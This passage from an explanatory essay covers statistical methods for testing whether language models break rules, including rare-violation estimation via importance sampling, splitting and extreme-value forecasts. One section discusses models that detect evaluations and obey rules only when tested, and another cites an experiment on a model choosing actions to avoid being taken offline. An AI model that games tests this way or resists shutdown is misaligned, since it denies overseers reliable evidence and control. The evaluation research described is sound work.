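In Wan and Wang's results, someone who had studied three other models could find 80% of a Qwen model's affected questions in 25 attempts, compared with about 43% for someone who chose at random. This directed search needed no earlier results from the Qwen model itself on combined changes. Collecting the results from the other models took more than 300,000 calls, but one person could do that and share the list.

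Testers can reply by running their own search and reporting how hard they looked. Kaur shows that a search that finds no violation can be strong evidence that a model's violation rate is acceptable, if the search would probably have found one in a model with an unacceptable rate and missed in a model with an acceptable rate. Suppose a search finds a violation in 90% of unacceptable models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is unacceptable fall by a factor of nine. If the unacceptable rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%, random testing would need about 4,400 consecutive passes to lower the odds by as much. A search that finds violations in 90% of both kinds of model gives no evidence when it finds nothing.

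The tester has to estimate those success rates from models whose faults are already known. A determined user may also find a method that the tester did not try. In theory, a model can contain hidden violations that no efficient black-box test, which uses only inputs and outputs, can find.

### Does the model recognise the test?

Kaur also notes that models can deliberately underperform when they detect that they are being evaluated. A model that detects a test of an axiom could likewise obey the axiom during the test and break it elsewhere. Such tests may be easy to recognise, since they often use templates, round numbers and invented names.

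Suppose a model recognises 90% of test cases and always obeys the axiom on those. Then only about 300 of 3,000 passes are evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and the bound on its violation rate there rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises every case, no number of passes can bound that rate. Kaur similarly argues that if the model adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is being tested, all the results together can provide no more information than that strategy does.

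Real traffic is again the best source of test inputs, because a model cannot reliably detect a test if the prompts, surrounding instructions and settings match ordinary use. The tester should send each version of a resume in a separate session, so that the model never sees both. An edit might still make a resume look artificial. To check whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test, a tester can test the same axiom on obvious test cases and on disguised ones. If the two sets are otherwise equally difficult, a higher violation rate on the disguised cases would suggest that it does.

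### Is it still the same version?

Developers replace models and change the instructions, tools and settings around them. An update that improves the average result can still introduce violations on cases that the old version handled correctly. Even on the day of the test, the tested system may differ from the one people use. The title of *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) describes one such gap, between a model that testers call from their own programs and the chatbot that the public uses.

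A tester can carry some of the old result over to a new version. If both versions give one fixed answer to each input, a new violation can arise only where at least one answer has changed. Therefore

new violation rate ≤ old violation rate + share of test cases in which any answer changed.

If the old rate was at most 0.1% and answers changed in 2% of test cases, the new rate is at most 2.1%. Measuring the change requires no oracle, because the tester only has to compare the answers. If an LLM's answers are random, the tester has to compare their probabilities instead.

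Retesting gives a more precise result, and earlier results can reduce the number of calls it takes. Wan and Wang estimate that a tester who already has the results of older models could check a new one on 300 questions with 10,000 to 13,000 calls. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* aims to keep about 65% of its test set the same from one round to the next so that results are comparable, and replaces the rest as the subject changes. It also keeps the prompts secret, since a developer who knew them could improve the model on those prompts alone.

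Regular retesting also helps when a developer changes a model unannounced. If a tester draws 300 new cases from current traffic each day, and an update raises the violation rate to 1%, the tester has a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation on the first day.

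## Estimating the probability of rare violations

A daily test of 300 cases will usually reveal a violation rate of 1%, but at a rate of 1 in 10,000 the tester would wait about a month, on average, for a single violation. Measuring such a rate takes much longer. In n independent tests with a true violation rate of p, the standard error of the measured rate, as a share of p, is

√((1 − p)/(np)).

If the violation probability p is 1 in 10,000, a million tests will produce about 100 violations, and the estimate of p will have a standard error of about 10% of p. If p is ten times smaller, achieving the same relative precision requires ten times as many tests.

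Rates this low matter when a model has many users. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, one violation per million messages would mean about 2,500 violations a day.

### Rare inputs and rare answers

A rare violation can come from an unusual input that the model always handles badly, or from an unusual answer to an ordinary input. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) write in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that most safety tests try many inputs but sample only one or a few answers to each. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without trying to bypass the models' safeguards. For each request, they compared one deterministic answer, generated by always choosing the most likely next token, with 10,000 answers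 sampled at temperature 1.

| Model | Complied on the deterministic try | Complied at least once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column depends heavily on the oracle, a small language model trained to recognise harmful answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a request that never led to a harmful answer would still have a 63% chance of at least one flag. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such oracles make mistakes. The five models tested are also small, and larger ones may behave differently.

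Rewording a request can change the probability of a violation by orders of magnitude, so a tester who measures the rate for one wording knows little about the rate for another. The LLM Grok-3 wrote 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, with no instruction to make them more effective. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer was 1.4 in 10 million, but for one paraphrase it was 1.4 in 1,000. The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, so the researchers checked a subset of 100 requests by direct sampling. When they sampled 100 answers to each original request, Llama complied at least once with 11% of the requests. When they used the paraphrase with the highest estimate for each request, it complied with 61%.

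### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes violations common in the test and then corrects for having done so. The tester draws answers from a second distribution, called the proposal, and counts each violation by how much less likely it is under the real model:

p̂ = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ).

Here k is the number of answers drawn, P(xᵢ) and Q(xᵢ) are the probabilities of answer xᵢ under the model and the proposal, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if the answer is a violation and 0 otherwise. The ratio P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ) is the answer's weight.

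Suppose a model picks the weaker of two resumes in 10 out of every 100,000 answers. It justifies this choice by the candidate's experience in 2 of those answers and by their references in the other 8. The table compares two proposals.

| Answer | Model | Good proposal | Weight | Poor proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger resume | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Weaker, citing experience | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.4999 | 0.00004 |
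| Weaker, citing references | 0.00008 | 0.4 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.8 |

In 1,000 answers from the good proposal, about 500 are violations, and each counts as 0.0002. The estimate is 500 × 0.0002/1,000, or 1 in 10,000, with a relative standard error of about 3%. Direct sampling would need ten million answers for the same precision.

The poor proposal also produces about 500 violations, so the tester has no obvious reason to distrust it. But in 90% of runs, none of the 1,000 answers cites references, and the estimate is only a fifth of the true rate. If one such answer appears, it adds 0.0008 to the estimate, which is then about eight times the true rate. The estimates average to the true rate over many runs, but a tester who does only one run will get an estimate that is far too low or far too high.

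Mistakes by the oracle also distort the estimate more. An answer that picks the stronger resume has a weight of 2, so if the oracle wrongly labels one as a violation, the estimate rises by 2/1,000, which is 20 times the true rate.

Angell and colleagues used a modified version of each model as the proposal. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. They also tried the method on flattery and invented facts, using 20 prompts for each, and the reduction in answers was largest where the behaviour was rarest. They checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples per request, leaving out requests for which none of those samples was harmful. The check therefore doesn't support their lowest estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4. A proposal that missed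 the main way the model fails would also produce estimates this low.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) also used modified models as proposals in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, testing importance sampling on events as rare as one in a billion whose probabilities they could establish independently. For one family of events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, including the computation needed to prepare the proposal. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from the small model GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth.

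Long answers make the weights harder to control, because the weight of an answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If a proposal makes each of 100 tokens 5% more likely than the model does, it makes the whole answer 131 times as likely. The tester also needs the token probabilities under both the model and the proposal, and a modified version of a proprietary model is usually available only to its developer.

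### Reaching a rare event in stages

Splitting divides one rare event into several more common ones. Suppose a model gives each resume a fixed score, and the gap is the better resume's score minus the weaker one's. Monotonicity fails when the gap is below zero. A tester could proceed as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 pairs of resumes and find the gap that separates the lowest tenth from the rest, say 8 points.
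2. Keep the 100 pairs below 8 points and make small random edits to copies of them until there are 1,000 pairs again. Reject any edit that raises the gap to 8 or more, and choose the edits so that the pairs still follow the input distribution within that limit.
3. Find the gap that separates the lowest tenth of the new pairs, say 4 points, and repeat.
4. Stop when a tenth of the pairs have a gap below zero.

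If this takes four rounds, the estimate is

P(gap < 0) = P(gap < 8) × P(gap < 4, given gap < 8) × P(gap < 2, given gap < 4) × P(gap < 0, given gap < 2) = 0.1⁴,

or 1 in 10,000. With 1,000 independent pairs in each round, the standard error would be about 19%, which direct sampling would match only after about 280,000 pairs. The real error is larger because edited copies of the same pair resemble each other.

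Splitting over inputs works even on models that the tester can only query. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses it on such models to search for prompts that produce severe responses. Splitting does need a graded measure of how close each case comes to a violation. If a screener answers only "shortlist" or "reject", the tester can't identify near misses from which to generate new cases, unless the screener's developer makes the token probabilities available.

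The copies can also cluster in one part of the input space. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026) describes this problem in engineering, where a system may have several separate ways to fail. If the first near misses are mostly resumes for sales jobs, later rounds may contain only those, and the estimate would then leave out violations on resumes for nursing jobs.

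Liu and colleagues apply splitting to answers instead of inputs. The model writes many answers to one prompt at the same time. At set points, software groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in a violation, then copies answers in small groups and drops some from large ones. Each answer carries a share of the total probability, and copying an answer divides its share among the copies. For example, if 10 of 1,000 unfinished answers seem more likely than the rest to end in a violation, they represent 1% of the probability. Expanding them to 500 gives each a share of 0.00002, and if five of the 500 end in a violation, the estimate is 1 in 10,000.

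All the text comes from the unmodified model, so the estimate is right on average however the software forms the groups, though poor groups make it less precise. The tester can also reuse the same answers after changing the definition of a violation, whereas an importance-sampling proposal built for the old definition may rarely produce violations under the new one.

### Testing the estimates against known probabilities

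*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied rare inputs. The models always chose the most likely next token, so only the input varied. Wu and Hilton drew random inputs of eight kinds, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Spanish text fragments, and estimated how often the model would output a particular token. The models had only one to four layers, so Wu and Hilton could run 4.3 billion inputs and find tokens whose true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 model calls.

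Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling that favoured inputs likely to produce the token. A third recorded the model's internal state on ordinary inputs, split each state into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 states into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This method assumes that the two parts vary independently. Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by the artificial states, and both beat direct sampling.

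Importance sampling over inputs has to find at least one input that causes the event, which is sometimes impossible. Wu and Hilton describe a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input into a 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but we can easily estimate that code's probability as 1 in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random. A trigger this hard to find could cause hidden violations of the kind mentioned earlier.

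In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, pointed out several problems with this comparison. Wu and Hilton had scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which is infinite when q is zero. Importance sampling often produced zeros for the rarest tokens because it found no input that triggered them. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester in practice would not have.

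The score also penalises underestimates more than overestimates. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, while one ten times too high scores 1.4. Parulekar and Liu proposed a score that stays finite at zero and lets the tester choose how much more to penalise underestimates. The choice changed the ranking. When the two kinds of error counted about equally, their own method, which applies splitting to the model's internal states, did best on two of the three models and tied on the other. When underestimates counted much more, the artificial states did better because they tended to overestimate. A tester deciding whether a model is safe to release might prefer that bias.

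Even the "true" probabilities were uncertain. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its measured rate has a relative standard error of about 48%. Methods that work on internal states are also limited because some of the states they generate may not correspond to any possible text. Parulekar and Liu treat their estimates as diagnostic evidence and say the estimates do not certify safety.

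### Forecasting from the worst test cases

A tester who cannot try 100,000 prompts can try 1,000 and extrapolate from those most likely to produce a violation. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* using extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. They estimate each test prompt's probability p of producing the unwanted behaviour, convert it to the score −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores. They then fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least that high, and extend the line to larger numbers of prompts.

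The line means that if we write the worst probability as 10⁻ˣ, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies x by the same fraction. For example, if x is typically 6 for the worst of 100 prompts and 4 for the worst of 1,000, each tenfold increase reduces x by a third.

| Prompts | x | Probability for the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
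| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1.7% |

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, mostly by measuring how likely Claude models were to produce one particular sentence. From at most 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% when the researchers fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

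Another of their experiments is closer to a test of an axiom. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to choose between two actions, one of which would, for example, help it avoid being taken offline. The researchers varied the instructions describing the model's role, and they forecast the highest probability of the unwanted choice. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05. It rose to 0.14 on questions where none of the tested instructions had pushed the probability above one half, and developers would most need a forecast in those cases.

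The method assumes that the tail continues smoothly beyond the worst tested prompts, which extreme-value theory partly supports. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three families of distributions, and the straight line corresponds to one of them, the Gumbel family. But a given model's scores may not belong to that family, and 1,000 prompts may be too few for the pattern to appear. Jones and colleagues also assume that users send the same kinds of prompts as the testers.

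The smoothness assumption fails when a violation depends on one unusual trigger. Suppose a model always violates an axiom when a prompt contains a certain phrase, and one prompt in 50,000 contains it. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of missing the phrase. The tester could then forecast, as in the table, that the worst of 100,000 prompts has a violation probability of 1.7%. But there is an 86% chance that at least one of them contains the phrase and so has a violation probability of 100%. Fitting the line more carefully would not help, because prompts without the phrase provide no information about it.

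Angell and colleagues combined importance sampling with a forecast of this kind. If a share s of prompts have a harm probability above some limit, then at least one of n new prompts exceeds it with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. They estimated s from 30% of their 7,725 paraphrased requests and accurately predicted the results for the other 70%. This was probably an easy test because, if they divided the paraphrases at random, as their description suggests, nearly every request in the second group also had paraphrases in the first.

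Developers might also train models to be easier to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) splits its training tasks into a small set for making the forecast and a large set that stands in for real use. It warns that if safety training lowers every risk score by the same factor, the shape of the tail doesn't change, so a forecast that was too low before may still be too low.

### Guaranteed lower bounds

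All the methods so far produce estimates that can be too high or too low. Nazeri and colleagues instead compute a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer, which is certain to be correct given the model's token probabilities and the oracle's verdicts. They treat the possible answers to a prompt as a tree in which each branch adds one token, and a partial answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities. The search follows the branches that look most likely to lead to harm. When it reaches a partial answer that is already harmful, it adds that answer's probability to a running total. Exploring more branches could only increase this total, so it never exceeds the true probability.

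For one harmful request to Llama 3.2 3B, a search that generated 1,000 tokens gave a lower bound of about 4 in 10 million on the probability of a harmful response. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens produced no harmful responses, so its Clopper-Pearson interval ran from zero to 5.2%. Together, the two results leave a range whose upper end is over 100,000 times its lower end.

A positive lower bound on the probability of a violation proves that the violation is possible, but it may be too rare to matter. For a request to Phi-4 at a temperature of 0.4, the bound was 3.6 × 10⁻³⁴. If that were the true probability, a model that gave a billion answers a day would produce a harmful one about every 3 × 10²⁴ days. The bound is still informative in principle, because the model could sample only from its ten most likely tokens at each step. This restriction gives many answers a probability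 of exactly zero, so a harmful answer could have been impossible.

A lower bound on the violation rate cannot prove that a model obeys a rule, because a bound of zero means only that the search has not found a violation yet. To prove that violations are rare, the tester would have to find acceptable answers whose probabilities add up to nearly 100%. If they added up to 60%, violations could still make up to 40% of answers. The total grows extremely slowly when answers are long, because each answer has a tiny probability. For example, an answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of only about 0.003%. For one-token answers, however, the tester can read the probability of every possible token and calculate the violation rate exactly.

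Testing an axiom also requires changing the search. Nazeri and colleagues assume that once a partial answer is harmful, nothing the model adds can make it harmless. But a model comparing two resumes might first favour the weaker one and end by favouring the stronger, so the tester should count only finished answers.

### Axioms that compare several answers

Researchers have tried these methods mostly on single harmful answers or single tokens, and there is little direct evidence of how well they work for axioms. An axiom such as transitivity is harder to handle because each test case needs several answers. Answers given in separate sessions are independent, so the weight of the test case is the product of their weights. Angell and colleagues suggest multiplying weights in the same way for conversations with several turns, but they did not test this.

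Multiplying the weights makes them more uneven. By a common rule of thumb, the effective sample size is about the number of samples divided by their average squared weight. If that average is 10 for one answer, 10,000 samples have an effective size of about 1,000. If each test case has three independent answers with similar weights, the average squared weight is about 10³, so 10,000 test cases have an effective size of only about 10.

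The tester can reduce this problem by modifying only the answer most likely to cause the violation. Suppose a model ranks a over b over c and follows that ranking in each comparison 99.99% of the time. Nearly all its cycles arise when it picks c over a and answers the other two questions as usual. If the proposal changes only that comparison, the other two answers keep a weight of 1. With many options, though, the tester may not know which comparison to change.

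Independence also allows a simpler method that needs no proposal. Suppose a better resume scores 80 in 99% of runs and 60 in the rest, while a weaker one scores 50 in 99% of runs and 70 in the rest. The weaker resume scores higher only when both unusual scores occur together, which happens once in 10,000 tests. Measuring this directly to within 10% takes a million pairs of answers, or two million calls. The tester can instead measure each 1% probability separately and multiply the results, which gives the same precision with about 40,000 calls. In practice, the tester compares every score for one resume with every score for the other. Wu and Hilton's artificial states rely on a similar recombination, but they assumed independence, which separate sessions guarantee here.

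This shortcut works only when the violation combines several moderately unusual answers. If the better resume scores 40 once in 10,000 runs, that answer alone causes the violation. The tester then again needs either a million calls for that resume or a good proposal. The tester also has to repeat the measurement for each pair of resumes, so the method does not help find the rare pairs on which the model usually fails.
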